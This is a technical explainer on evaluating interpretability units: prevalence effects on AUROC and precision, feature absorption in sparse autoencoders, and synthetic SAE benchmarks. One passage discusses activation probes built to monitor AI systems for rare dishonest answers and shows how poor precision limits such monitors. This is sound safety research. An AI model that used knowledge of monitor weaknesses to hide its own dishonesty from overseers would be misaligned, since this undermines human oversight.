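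Balanced class weights affect some of the 2023 results more than others. They would push the compound-word neurons towards higher recall than precision even if the neurons were not polysemantic. The better evidence of polysemanticity is that these neurons also fired on unrelated phrases in ordinary text. For the passive-verb neuron, the better evidence likewise comes from the team's examination of which other tokens activated it. The weights can't explain the high precision and low recall of the verb neuron L9.N7566, because balanced weights favour recall.

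One way to check is to raise the threshold and see whether precision improves. For the normally distributed neuron at a prevalence of 0.01, requiring an activation of at least 4 raises precision to 0.98, although recall falls to 0.16. The balanced probe's precision was therefore low because it counted weak activations. In the invented title example, the neuron responds equally to titles and section titles, so precision stays at 0.45 however high the threshold is. Precision that stays low as the threshold rises is much better evidence that the neuron represents something other than the label, but it doesn't show whether that is a broader concept or several unrelated ones.

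High precision at a high threshold shows that a neuron's strongest activations are specific to the concept, but other parts of the model may also respond to its weaker activations.

### Why AUROC does not change with prevalence

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under this curve. Recall uses only the positives and the false positive rate uses only the negatives, so adding more negatives of the same kind changes neither, apart from random variation. AUROC therefore doesn't depend on prevalence.

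It also means that AUROC can't show how many false positives there are for each true one. The normally distributed neuron has an AUROC of 0.983, so a random negative has a higher activation than a random positive only 1.7% of the time. But at a prevalence of 0.001, there are 999 negatives for every positive. On average, 17 of them have a higher activation than the positive. In general, the average number of negatives ranked above a random positive, for each positive in the data, is

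$$(1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Shabalin and Piotrowski's phrase neurons had a mean AUROC of 0.988, although the text that activated them most strongly almost never contained the phrase. If a phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens, an AUROC of 0.988 would mean that about 1,200 negatives score higher than a typical positive. Much of the discrepancy could be because the phrases are rare, though differences between the probing dataset and the web corpus may also contribute.

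*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, includes a classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of only 0.32. Average precision summarises a classifier's precision across levels of recall, so it reflects the false positives that come with a rare class.

Recent work on probes often uses measures that don't depend on prevalence. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from few positive examples. They tested the probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and reported AUROC and recall at a 1% false positive rate. On spam, with one to ten positives, training on many extra negatives instead of balanced data raised this recall by an average of 9.3 points for the five best probes.

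These measures are suitable for comparing training methods, but the paper's motivation was to monitor AI systems for rare misbehaviour, where precision also matters. If one answer in a thousand were dishonest, a probe with a recall of 0.90 at a false positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 0.08. The paper used a balanced test set to prevent class imbalance from skewing the scores, but this was unnecessary because neither measure depends on the share of positives.

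*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the common advice to replace AUROC with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) whenever positives are rare. AUROC has the same meaning at any prevalence, while AUPRC changes with prevalence, which a researcher may or may not want. AUROC's constant meaning is an advantage when comparing how well units separate concepts across tasks with different shares of positives, such as the 113 that Choi and colleagues used. But AUROC is not enough to determine what a unit's activation indicates in ordinary text.

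### Better ways to measure a rare concept

A precision-recall curve shows precision and recall at every threshold, so it doesn't depend on the threshold set in training. For a single neuron, it doesn't depend on the class weights either. It would show whether precision rises at high activations, as it does for the normally distributed neuron, or stays low, as in the title example.

Average precision reduces the curve to one number. If $P_i$ and $R_i$ are the precision and recall at the $i$-th threshold, going from strict to lenient, then

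$$\text{AP} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

A neuron that ranks tokens at random has an average precision of about the prevalence $\pi$. An average precision of 0.3 is therefore poor on a dataset where a quarter of the examples are positive, but impressive for a concept with a prevalence of 0.001. Two units can also have the same average precision, or the same F1, when one detects a few cases very reliably and the other detects many cases moderately well.

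Recall at a fixed precision avoids this ambiguity. The researcher chooses a precision, such as 0.9, and reports the unit's highest recall at that precision or above. For the normally distributed neuron, this recall is 0.84 at a prevalence of 0.2, 0.36 at 0.01 and 0.11 at 0.001. The choice of 0.9 is arbitrary, but the result is easy to interpret as the share of cases the unit detects reliably.

All of these measures still depend on the share of positives in the dataset. Researchers can correct for this by estimating $R$ and $F$ on a convenient dataset, then putting them into the precision formula with the prevalence they care about. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends this over building a test set with the natural share of positives, which would contain very few of them. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) likewise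 suggests plotting the curve at the target population's prevalence, and at several values if the prevalence is uncertain.

In the invented title example, the random negatives give a false positive rate of 18/1,009 and titles have a prevalence of 15/1,024, so the re-weighting formula returns the true precision of 0.45. Real estimates would be less exact, because a small random sample may contain few or no section titles.

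Hard negatives address that weakness. These are examples that lack the concept but resemble it closely enough to confuse a probe, such as section titles here. If half the negatives were section titles, the neuron would fire on that half, and its precision on a dataset with 26% positives would drop from 0.95 to 0.41. The researcher would then see that the neuron doesn't distinguish paper titles from section titles. But 0.41 is not an estimate of precision in ordinary text, because section titles are far more common in this dataset than in ordinary text.

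Researchers can use hard negatives and still estimate natural precision if they keep groups of negatives separate. If group $g$ makes up a share $s_g$ of the negatives in ordinary text and has a false positive rate $F_g$, then

$$F = \sum_g s_g\,F_g$$

A few hundred section-title tokens are enough to measure $F_g$ for that group, and a count over ordinary papers gives $s_g$. The remaining difficulty is thinking of the right groups. The compound-word negatives, for example, contained none of the unrelated phrases that also activated the neurons. Looking at what activates a unit in unselected text, as the team did for the title neuron, can reveal overlooked groups.

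### Metrics for explanations of neurons

Many researchers now use language models to write short explanations of what a unit responds to. Judging these explanations is closely related to probing, since both compare a unit's activations with labels for a concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 measures used to judge them.

Two tests check a measure by starting with labels that match a unit well and making them worse. The missing-labels test removes half of the positive labels at random, as if the explanation were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, as if the explanation were too broad. A reliable measure's score should fall in both tests. The tests covered units in image and language models, and simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

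They treat the unit's activity as the truth and the explanation as the prediction, so what they call recall is a probe's precision, and vice versa. In probe terms, precision never fell when they added labels. When they removed labels, recall fell for only 46% of real units and for none of the simulated ones. F1, which is the same under either definition, fell for at least 93% of units in every test.

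The AUROC of a unit used as a classifier passed the extra-labels test but failed the missing-labels test, where it fell noticeably for only 53% of real units. The main cause of such failures was rarity. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the labeled tokens, which make up one token in a thousand, and half of them lose their labels. Precision falls from 1 to 0.5 and F1 from 1 to 0.67. The false positive rate rises only from 0 to 0.0005, so AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.99975. The title neuron is a very similar case, because its labels covered paper titles but not section titles.

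F1 did well in these tests because positives were not over-represented in the data. With 26% positives and random negatives, as in the title example, F1 can be almost as insensitive as AUROC. Oikarinen and his co-authors found a related problem with a common shortcut that takes half the examples from the unit's strongest activations and half at random. The correlation between labels and activations passed both tests on ordinary samples but failed the extra-labels test on samples chosen this way. These samples contain few cases where the concept is present and the unit is inactive, so they hide low recall.

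Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each measure ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, using units whose correct concept they knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, F1 0.81 and AUROC in the probing sense 0.76. The area under a probe's precision-recall curve scored only 0.69, although the same measure scored 0.84 with the roles of unit and concept swapped. The area under a probe's curve may therefore not be the best score for choosing among many explanations, though the curve is useful for studying one unit and one concept. Correlation may do better than F1 because it uses the full range of activations and needs no threshold.

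SAE latents are zero on most inputs, so zero is a natural threshold. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) counts a latent as active whenever it is above zero and compares these activations with human labels for images. This removes the influence of class weights but treats weak and strong activations alike.

For concepts that need several latents, they add one latent at a time and count the concept as present if any of them is active. As in the part-of-speech groups, false positives accumulate under this rule, while low recall in a single latent matters less. They therefore select latents with a score that favours precision:

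$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{0.25 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The two probes in the earlier example have the same F1 but different $F_{0.5}$ scores. Probe A, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.50, scores 0.81, while Probe B, with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.95, scores 0.55. Klotz and his co-authors also subtract the score of an untrained SAE, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a good match by chance.

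## First letters in sparse autoencoders: precise latents that miss cases

The first letter of a word is a convenient concept for testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because the correct label is always clear. Chanin and colleagues used it in the 2024 study that introduced the term "absorption". They found latents that appear to detect words starting with a particular letter but, for no obvious reason, are inactive on some of those words.

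### The spelling task

The team worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the activations of its Gemma 2 models. They used residual stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a wide range of L0 values.

Every word in the dataset was a single token of English letters. The prompts contained a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Gemma 2 2B is good at this task, even for long tokens, so its activations must contain the answer. The team recorded the residual stream at the token "dog".

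For each of the 26 letters, they trained a dense probe on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. They then looked for the SAE latent that best matched the probe. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $e$ is a latent's encoder direction, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(w, e) = \frac{w \cdot e}{\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert e \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For most letters, one or two latents stood out clearly. The team also tried choosing the latent with a 1-sparse probe, training a classifier with an L1 penalty and taking the latent with the largest positive weight. This gave almost the same F1 scores, so the findings don't depend much on how they picked the latent.

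No SAE matched the dense probe's F1. Precision and recall varied widely between SAEs, and those with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall.

These scores are for single words in spelling prompts. The negative examples also consist of English letters, so precision does not measure whether a latent fires on numbers, punctuation or unrelated passages. Recall may also differ in ordinary text, where "short" is far more common than a rare word. If each token is equally common in the dataset, missing either one lowers recall by the same amount.

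### What counts as firing

Gemma Scope's SAEs use the JumpReLU activation function, which gives each latent a learned threshold and sets its activation to zero below that threshold. To count a case of absorption, Chanin and colleagues require the latents for the letter to be fully off, so any activation above zero counts as firing. They state no separate cut-off for their precision and recall scores. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual convention, which also treats a latent as active when its activation is above zero.

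A 1-sparse probe fitted by logistic regression may set its threshold above zero, and it then also misses words that activate the latent only weakly.

### Latent 6510 and the word "short"

In one of the SAEs, at layer 3 with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words starting with S and has an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt with several S words, it was active on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word such as "SHORT", was active instead.

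Latent 1085 also carries some information about the letter. The cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the probe for S is 0.12, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. Its activation on "short" is about five times that of latent 6510, presumably measured on other S words because latent 6510 is inactive on "short". If the decoder direction has length 1, a latent's contribution along the probe's direction is its activation multiplied by this similarity. Latent 1085 therefore contributes about as much on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so the residual stream contains a normal amount of "starts with S" even though latent 6510 is off.

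To test whether the model uses this contribution, the team zero-ablated each latent and measured the effect on

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

where $g_y$ is the logit of the correct letter and the sum covers the other 25 letters. An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, so they added the reconstruction error back to make sure that only the ablation could change the model's answer. Ablating latent 1085 changed $m$ by more than 6, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5.

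This still left open whether the letter information mattered or something else about the word "short". The team therefore removed the letter component from latent 1085's decoder direction $d$. If $p$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, what remains is

$$d' = d - (d \cdot p)\,p$$

Ablating this remainder had no significant effect. The component along the probe's direction therefore accounts for the latent's influence on the answer.

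In a separate experiment, the team tried to change the model's answer by setting the latent for the correct letter to zero and raising the latent for another, randomly chosen letter to its usual level. Even in the layers where this worked best, it changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption may explain some of the failures, because setting a latent to zero has no effect if it was already off.

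### Why a sparsity penalty favours absorption

Every occurrence of "short" is also a word starting with S. Chanin and colleagues call such a pair hierarchical, with "starts with S" as the parent and "short" as the child. They reproduced the problem in a toy model with four artificial concepts, represented by directions at right angles to one another. The parent was present in 25% of inputs and each of the other three in 5%. They trained an SAE with four latents on these inputs, penalizing the latents' total activation.

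When the four concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned exactly one latent for each. The team then made one of the rarer concepts, the child, occur only with the parent, still in 5% of all inputs. The parent's latent then switched off whenever the child was present, and the child's latent contributed both concepts' directions. The other two latents did not change.

The SAE learned this solution because it needs less activation:

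| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents without absorption | Active latents with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the sparsity penalty decides between them. Chanin and colleagues proved that intermediate solutions follow the same pattern. Let $p$ and $c$ be the directions of the parent and the child, and let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The parent's latent has the encoder direction $p - \delta c$ and the decoder direction $p$, while the child's latent has the encoder direction $c$ and the decoder direction $c + \delta p$. When both concepts are present, the input is $p + c$, the activations are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

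$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The average total activation is $0.05(2-\delta) + 0.20 = 0.30 - 0.05\,\delta$, which falls steadily as absorption increases. Training that reduces this average by gradient descent ends at $\delta = 1$, as long as the SAE's weights have this form.

In the proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer as it takes on part of the parent's. Many SAEs fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, so the child's latent must activate more strongly to compensate. At full absorption, its activation is $\sqrt{2}$ and the average is about 0.27, still less than 0.30.

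Absorption can occur even without a penalty on activation. TopK SAEs instead limit how many latents can be active at once, and absorption lets another latent be active within that limit, which improves the reconstruction. In a second toy model with 12 concepts, a TopK SAE also showed absorption.

In the first toy model, the parent's latent never fires without the parent, so its precision is 1. It misses the 5% of inputs that also contain the child, so its recall is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89. In general, if a share $s$ of the parent's occurrences include a child and absorption is complete, recall is $1 - s$ and precision stays at 1.

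Gurnee and colleagues took high precision with low recall as a sign that a unit represents something narrower than the labelled concept. That is literally true of an absorbed latent, since "starts with S but isn't the word 'short'" is narrower than "starts with S". But this isn't a sensible narrower concept, since the word is excluded only because the SAE has a separate latent for it. A researcher looking for something the missed words have in common would therefore fail unless they also checked which other latents are active on those words.

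Absorption can also be partial. In another toy experiment, the team let the strength of the parent concept vary slightly. When parent and child were both present at full strength, the parent's latent activated at 0.22, compared with 1 when the parent occurred alone. Its activation fell to 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.90 and to zero when it was 0.75. The child's latent adds a fixed proportion of the parent's direction, so the parent's latent supplies the difference. A cut-off of zero counts the activations of 0.22 and 0.12 as hits, while a cut-off of 0.5 would count all three cases with the child present as misses.

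Partial absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy either. In a variant where 5% of the child's occurrences lacked the parent, the parent latent's activation still fell from 1 to 0.67 when both were present.

### When one latent splits into two

A latent can also have low recall because the SAE has split the concept among several latents. For example, an SAE at layer 0 has one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" (number 7112) and another for words starting with a capital "L" (number 7657), so each misses the words that the other detects. Chanin and colleagues don't regard this kind of feature splitting as a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find and describe.

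They detect splitting with k-sparse probes. If F1 rises by more than 0.03 when the probe goes from $k$ to $k+1$ latents, they count the extra latent as part of a split. For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. For N, which has no split, no additional latent raised F1 by as much as 0.01. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would have separated cases like these, so they chose a value in the middle.

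The test distinguishes splitting from absorption because one extra latent usually recovers much more of a split concept than of an absorbed one. Suppose the main latent for S covers 80% of the words and 20 latents for individual words each absorb another 1%. If precision stays at 1, adding one of these latents raises recall from 0.80 to 0.81 and F1 from 0.889 to 0.895, an increase far below the threshold. A probe would need all 21 latents to find every case.

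The distinction between splitting and absorption is therefore partly one of size. In the toy model with a 25% parent and a 5% child, adding the child's latent to the probe raises F1 from 0.89 to 1, so the test would classify the standard example of absorption as splitting. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, any latent that adds more than about five points of recall passes the threshold. A latent for a single S word will rarely add that much in a vocabulary with many S words.

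### Counting cases of absorption

To find out how common absorption is, the team turned their analysis of "short" into a procedure:

1. Use the F1 test to find all the main latents for a letter, which may be one latent or several.
2. Collect the words that the dense probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate how much ablating each of the other active latents would change the model's answer. The team used integrated gradients, a faster approximation to ablating them one by one.
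4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent whose ablation does most to lower the correct letter's score has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of true positives of the dense probe}}$$

Suppose the dense probe correctly identifies 1,000 words that begin with S, the main latents miss 200 of them, and 120 of those misses pass the fourth step. The absorption rate is then 120/1,000, or 0.12. The other 80 misses remain unexplained, so low recall alone does not measure absorption.

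The team chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. Absorbing latents typically had a cosine similarity between 0.05 and 0.15, so the 0.025 threshold mainly excludes latents unrelated to the letter. They expect any threshold between 0.5 and 3.0 for the difference in effect to work about as well as 1.0.

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0, and its rate varied greatly between letters.

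Chanin and colleagues think their figures are probably too low. The procedure counts a word only if a single latent has by far the largest effect, so it misses cases where two latents share the letter's direction. It also misses partial absorption, because it excludes a word if even one main latent is weakly active. And it doesn't work after layer 17, because by then Gemma 2 2B has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating a latent at the original word no longer affects the answer, whether or not absorption has occurred.

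Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, adapted the measure for their set of SAE tests after finding absorbed words that the original procedure had missed. Their version includes partial absorption and cases with several absorbing latents, and it works at every layer. It replaces the ablation with the share of the letter information that a latent contributes:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{f_i\,(d_i \cdot p)}{a \cdot p}$$

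Here $f_i$ is the latent's activation, $d_i$ its decoder direction, $a$ the original activation vector and $p$ the probe's direction. *AbsTopK* (2025), which uses these tests to evaluate a new type of SAE, gives the default minimum share as 0.4. The original procedure included an ablation to show that the model uses the absorbed direction, but this score omits the ablation and so doesn't show this.

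### Missed cases outside spelling

First letters are unusual because every word has one and many common words have their own latents. But the explanation of absorption doesn't depend on spelling, so absorption should also occur in other hierarchies. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", which each had their own latent.

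*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of related concepts. It counts a case as full absorption only if every main latent is effectively inactive (activation below $10^{-8}$) and another latent accounts for at least 40% of the probe's direction.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies families such as fruit, with apple and banana as members, but uses "absorption" for almost the opposite problem. It calls a family absorbed when the SAE represents all its members by one shared direction instead of giving each its own latent. A probe for "apple" would then find a fruit latent with high recall and low precision. The results therefore don't measure how often a general latent misses specific cases.

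Most concepts can't be labeled as reliably as first letters. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided the need for labels by asking a language model to write new texts. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and gave them to GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They gave the model only the passages, because a poor description of the latent could have led it to write texts without the feature the latent detects.

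They applied the method to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. From a sample of 10,000 latents, they kept the 2,061 that were active often enough and still responded when the passages were cut to about 20 tokens. Most of these had high sensitivity. They also had interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can predict when a latent will be active from a description of it. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, and 23 of those had at most 0.2.

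About 6% of the latents that seemed easy to interpret failed on at least half of the new texts. The filtering may have affected this figure, because it removed almost four fifths of the sample and probably favoured latents for simple concepts. With only ten texts per latent, chance also affects the scores. A latent that responds to 70% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time but 0.2 or less only about 0.2% of the time, so the 23 lowest scores are more convincing evidence than the rest.

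The new texts might also have lacked whatever the latents respond to. To check, the team showed people 62 new texts that had failed to activate a highly interpretable latent, along with passages that did activate it. The annotators rated 79% of the new texts "indistinguishable" from those passages, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. Poorly written texts are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures. People could still have overlooked a subtle property, such as the type of sentence a word must appear in for the latent to respond.

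Sensitivity is similar to recall, but the two can differ considerably because the new texts resemble passages that already activate the latent. Ten of those 15 passages are among the ones that activate it most strongly. A latent for S words that misses only "short" would probably have perfect sensitivity, because few if any of the ten new texts would contain that word. The method is better at finding latents that respond to only an arbitrary part of what they seem to represent.

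Tian and colleagues describe absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity. Average sensitivity fell as the number of latents grew in all seven types of SAE they tested, just as absorption increased with size in the spelling experiments. The similarity suggests that absorption contributes to the failures, but establishing this would require showing that another latent supplies the missing direction, as latent 1085 does for "short".

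### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

Chanin and colleagues found that changing an SAE's size or L0 could reduce absorption but not eliminate it. The best-known remedy changes the training objective instead. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, contain several dictionaries inside one another. The smallest consists of the first $m_1$ latents, the next of the first $m_2$, and so on, and each must reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. Bussmann and colleagues add up the errors:

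$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert a - \hat a_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Their full objective also includes an auxiliary term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.

In the toy model, suppose the parent's latent is in the smallest dictionary and the child's latent is only in a larger one. When both concepts are present, the smallest dictionary can represent only the parent. Its squared error is 1 if the parent's latent is active, because only the child is missing, and 2 if that latent is off, because both are missing. Absorption therefore makes the smallest dictionary's reconstruction worse, which counteracts the pressure towards sparsity.

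Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with ordinary SAEs of the same size. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per letter, while BatchTopK needed three. In the children's story model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and a general latent for female names that still responded to both.

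The drawbacks were slightly worse reconstruction (70% of the variance in the activations explained instead of 72%) and about 50% more training time. Karvonen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries increased absorption in every type of SAE they tested, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

However, the small inner dictionaries can mix correlated concepts together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents does this because representing two concepts imperfectly can give a lower error than representing only one of them well. They trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent concept and a child concept that was present in a fifth of the parent's occurrences. The latent's component along the child's direction was about a quarter as large as its component along the parent's.

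This hedging doesn't make the latent fire on more inputs if the child concept never occurs without its parent. If the two concepts are correlated instead, the latent may also fire when only the second is present, which would lower its precision. Making an SAE smaller to avoid absorption can therefore replace missed cases with false positives.

Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent's encoder, while hedging adds it, so the two can partly cancel out. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the training objective. On Gemma 2 2B, a Matryoshka SAE that gave each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one did better at sparse probing than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE, and its absorption remained low. But a single set of weights can't always balance the two effects for every concept. Small gains in sparse probing also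 need careful testing, because Chanin's later audit of SAEBench found that most of its measures could hardly distinguish between variants of a Matryoshka SAE. He did not audit the absorption measure, because it is meant to diagnose one specific failure rather than overall quality.

Several newer methods aim to reduce absorption without nested dictionaries. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for inconsistency across samples and compares it with a method that keeps decoder directions close to right angles. These are some of its results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where a higher fidelity score indicates a better reconstruction:

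| Method | Absorption | Latents per letter | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.199 | 1.12 | 0.960 |
| Right-angle method | 0.061 | 1.12 | 0.962 |
| C²R, weight 5 | 0.059 | 1.08 | 0.963 |
| C²R, weight 10 | 0.043 | 1.04 | 0.952 |

Both methods reduce absorption by more than two thirds, and at a weight of 5 their results are almost the same. A weight of 10 lowers absorption further but also reduces fidelity somewhat. The largest difference in latents per letter, between averages of 1.12 and 1.04, amounts to only two latents across all 26 letters (29 versus 27).

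*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the training text, because absorption depends on concepts that regularly occur together. It reports consistently lower absorption on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds a hierarchy into the dictionary and evaluates it with the same first-letter tests, counting a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4.

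These evaluations rely heavily on spelling, so they provide little evidence about recall for other concepts. The scores are also hard to compare between papers. BatchTopK has an absorption rate of 0.49 in the Matryoshka experiments and 0.199 in *C²R*, although both used layer 12 of the same model. A reduction in absorption is meaningful only if the baseline has the same dictionary size and L0 and is scored with the same version of the absorption measure.

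## Synthetic data with known answers: how sparsity trades precision against recall

With a real language model, a low score may reflect a problem with the unit or with the labels. The passive-verb neuron's precision, for instance, depended on which participles the labels counted as passive verbs. Nobody can settle such cases for certain, because nobody knows which concepts the model represents. *SynthSAEBench* replaces the language model with a program that generates activations from a known list of concepts. Researchers can then train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on these activations and check every latent against the known concepts.

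### Building the artificial activations

The program gives each of 16,384 concepts a fixed direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions. For every sample, it decides which concepts are present, assigns each of them a strength $c_i$, and adds them up with a fixed offset $b$:

$$a = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

SAEs rest on the assumption that language models represent concepts in this way, so the data should suit them well.

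There are about 21 times as many concepts as dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The absolute cosine similarity between a concept's direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. The team estimates that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have similar overlap if it represented a billion concepts.

Concept frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do. The base probabilities range from 0.4 for the most common concept to 0.0005 for the rarest. On average, 34 concepts are present at once, so the true L0 of the data is 34.

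To make some concepts occur together, the program draws a normally distributed number $g_i$ for each concept. The concept is present if

$$g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is its probability and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The cut-off is 0.25 for a probability of 0.4 and 3.29 for a probability of 0.0005. Each $g_i$ is partly a mixture of 25 shared random factors, so concepts that depend on the same factors tend to appear in the same samples. These correlations are weak. At the benchmark's settings, the typical correlation between two of the numbers is only about 0.05.

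The hierarchy is much stricter. It arranges 10,880 of the concepts in 128 trees, each with one concept at the top, four below it, 16 below those and 64 at the bottom. A concept can be present only if its parent is, and siblings never occur together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. The program raises the basic probabilities to offset the occurrences these rules remove.

### Scoring latents against the truth

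The standard SAE for this benchmark has 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of concepts. The team chose this size because they believe SAEs for language models are also too small to give every concept a latent.

The benchmark matches each latent to the concept whose direction is most similar to the latent's decoder direction, then computes the latent's precision and recall for that concept. The probing score is the mean F1 over all latents. Unlike a 1-sparse probe, the benchmark matches by direction, so a latent can't be selected because it classified well by chance. It also always uses a cut-off of zero.

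The team trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each value. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88. The team also trained a logistic regression on the raw activations for each of the 4,096 most frequent concepts. These dense probes averaged 0.980 precision, 0.968 recall and 0.974 F1.

The labels are exact, so label errors can't explain why the SAEs did worse. But the comparison somewhat favours the dense probes, because they learned from the correct labels and the team tried 499 thresholds for each concept, keeping the one with the best F1 on validation data. The SAEs were trained without labels and had no tuned threshold.

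The dense probes had a mean AUROC of 0.9999, but for every 1,000 occurrences of a concept, they missed about 32 and produced about 20 false positives. These errors barely lower AUROC because the concepts are rare. On average, each of the 4,096 concepts is present in about 0.6% of samples, so 1,000 positives come with about 163,000 negatives, and 20 false positives give a false positive rate of only 0.00012.

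### Why a higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision

As L0 rose, the latents' recall increased and their precision fell. The paper reports this pattern without deriving it, but much of it follows from the definitions. If $U$ is the set of samples on which a latent is active and $C$ the set in which its concept is present, then

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{|U|}{|C|}$$

A latent therefore has higher recall than precision if it is active more often than its concept is present, and higher precision than recall if it is active less often.

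L0 is the average number of latents active per sample, so it limits both precision and recall. According to the benchmark's documentation, about 25 of the 34 concepts in an average sample are among the 4,096 most frequent. Suppose each latent matches a different one of these 4,096. With an L0 of 15, the SAE can detect at most 15 of the 25 concepts, so recall is at most 60%. With an L0 of 45, at least 20 of the 45 active latents must be wrong, so precision is at most 56%. These limits apply to all activations counted together. The benchmark gives every latent equal weight, so its averages can exceed them.

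We can also work out which activations a change in L0 adds or removes. When a concept is present, it contributes a strength of about 4 to 5 to a latent that reads exactly that concept's direction. The latent also picks up interference from every other concept whose direction overlaps with its own. Activation vectors in the benchmark have an average length of 28, so their component along a typical direction is about $28/\sqrt{768} \approx 1$. Interference is usually much weaker than the concept, but it affects every sample, while the concept is present in only about one in 164.

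An SAE reaches a lower L0 by discarding weak activations, which amounts to raising the latents' thresholds. The table below shows what happens if interference follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the concept's strength is 4.5, and all 4,096 latents behave in the same way:

| Threshold | L0 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 17 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
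| 3.5 | 22 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 3.25 | 25 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 3.0 | 29 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 2.5 | 50 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

Lowering the threshold from 4.0 to 3.5 adds mostly correct activations, because many true cases lie in that range. Lowering it from 3.0 to 2.5 adds about 21 activations per sample, and only one of them is correct. By then the latents already detect nearly every true case, so the added activations are mostly interference.

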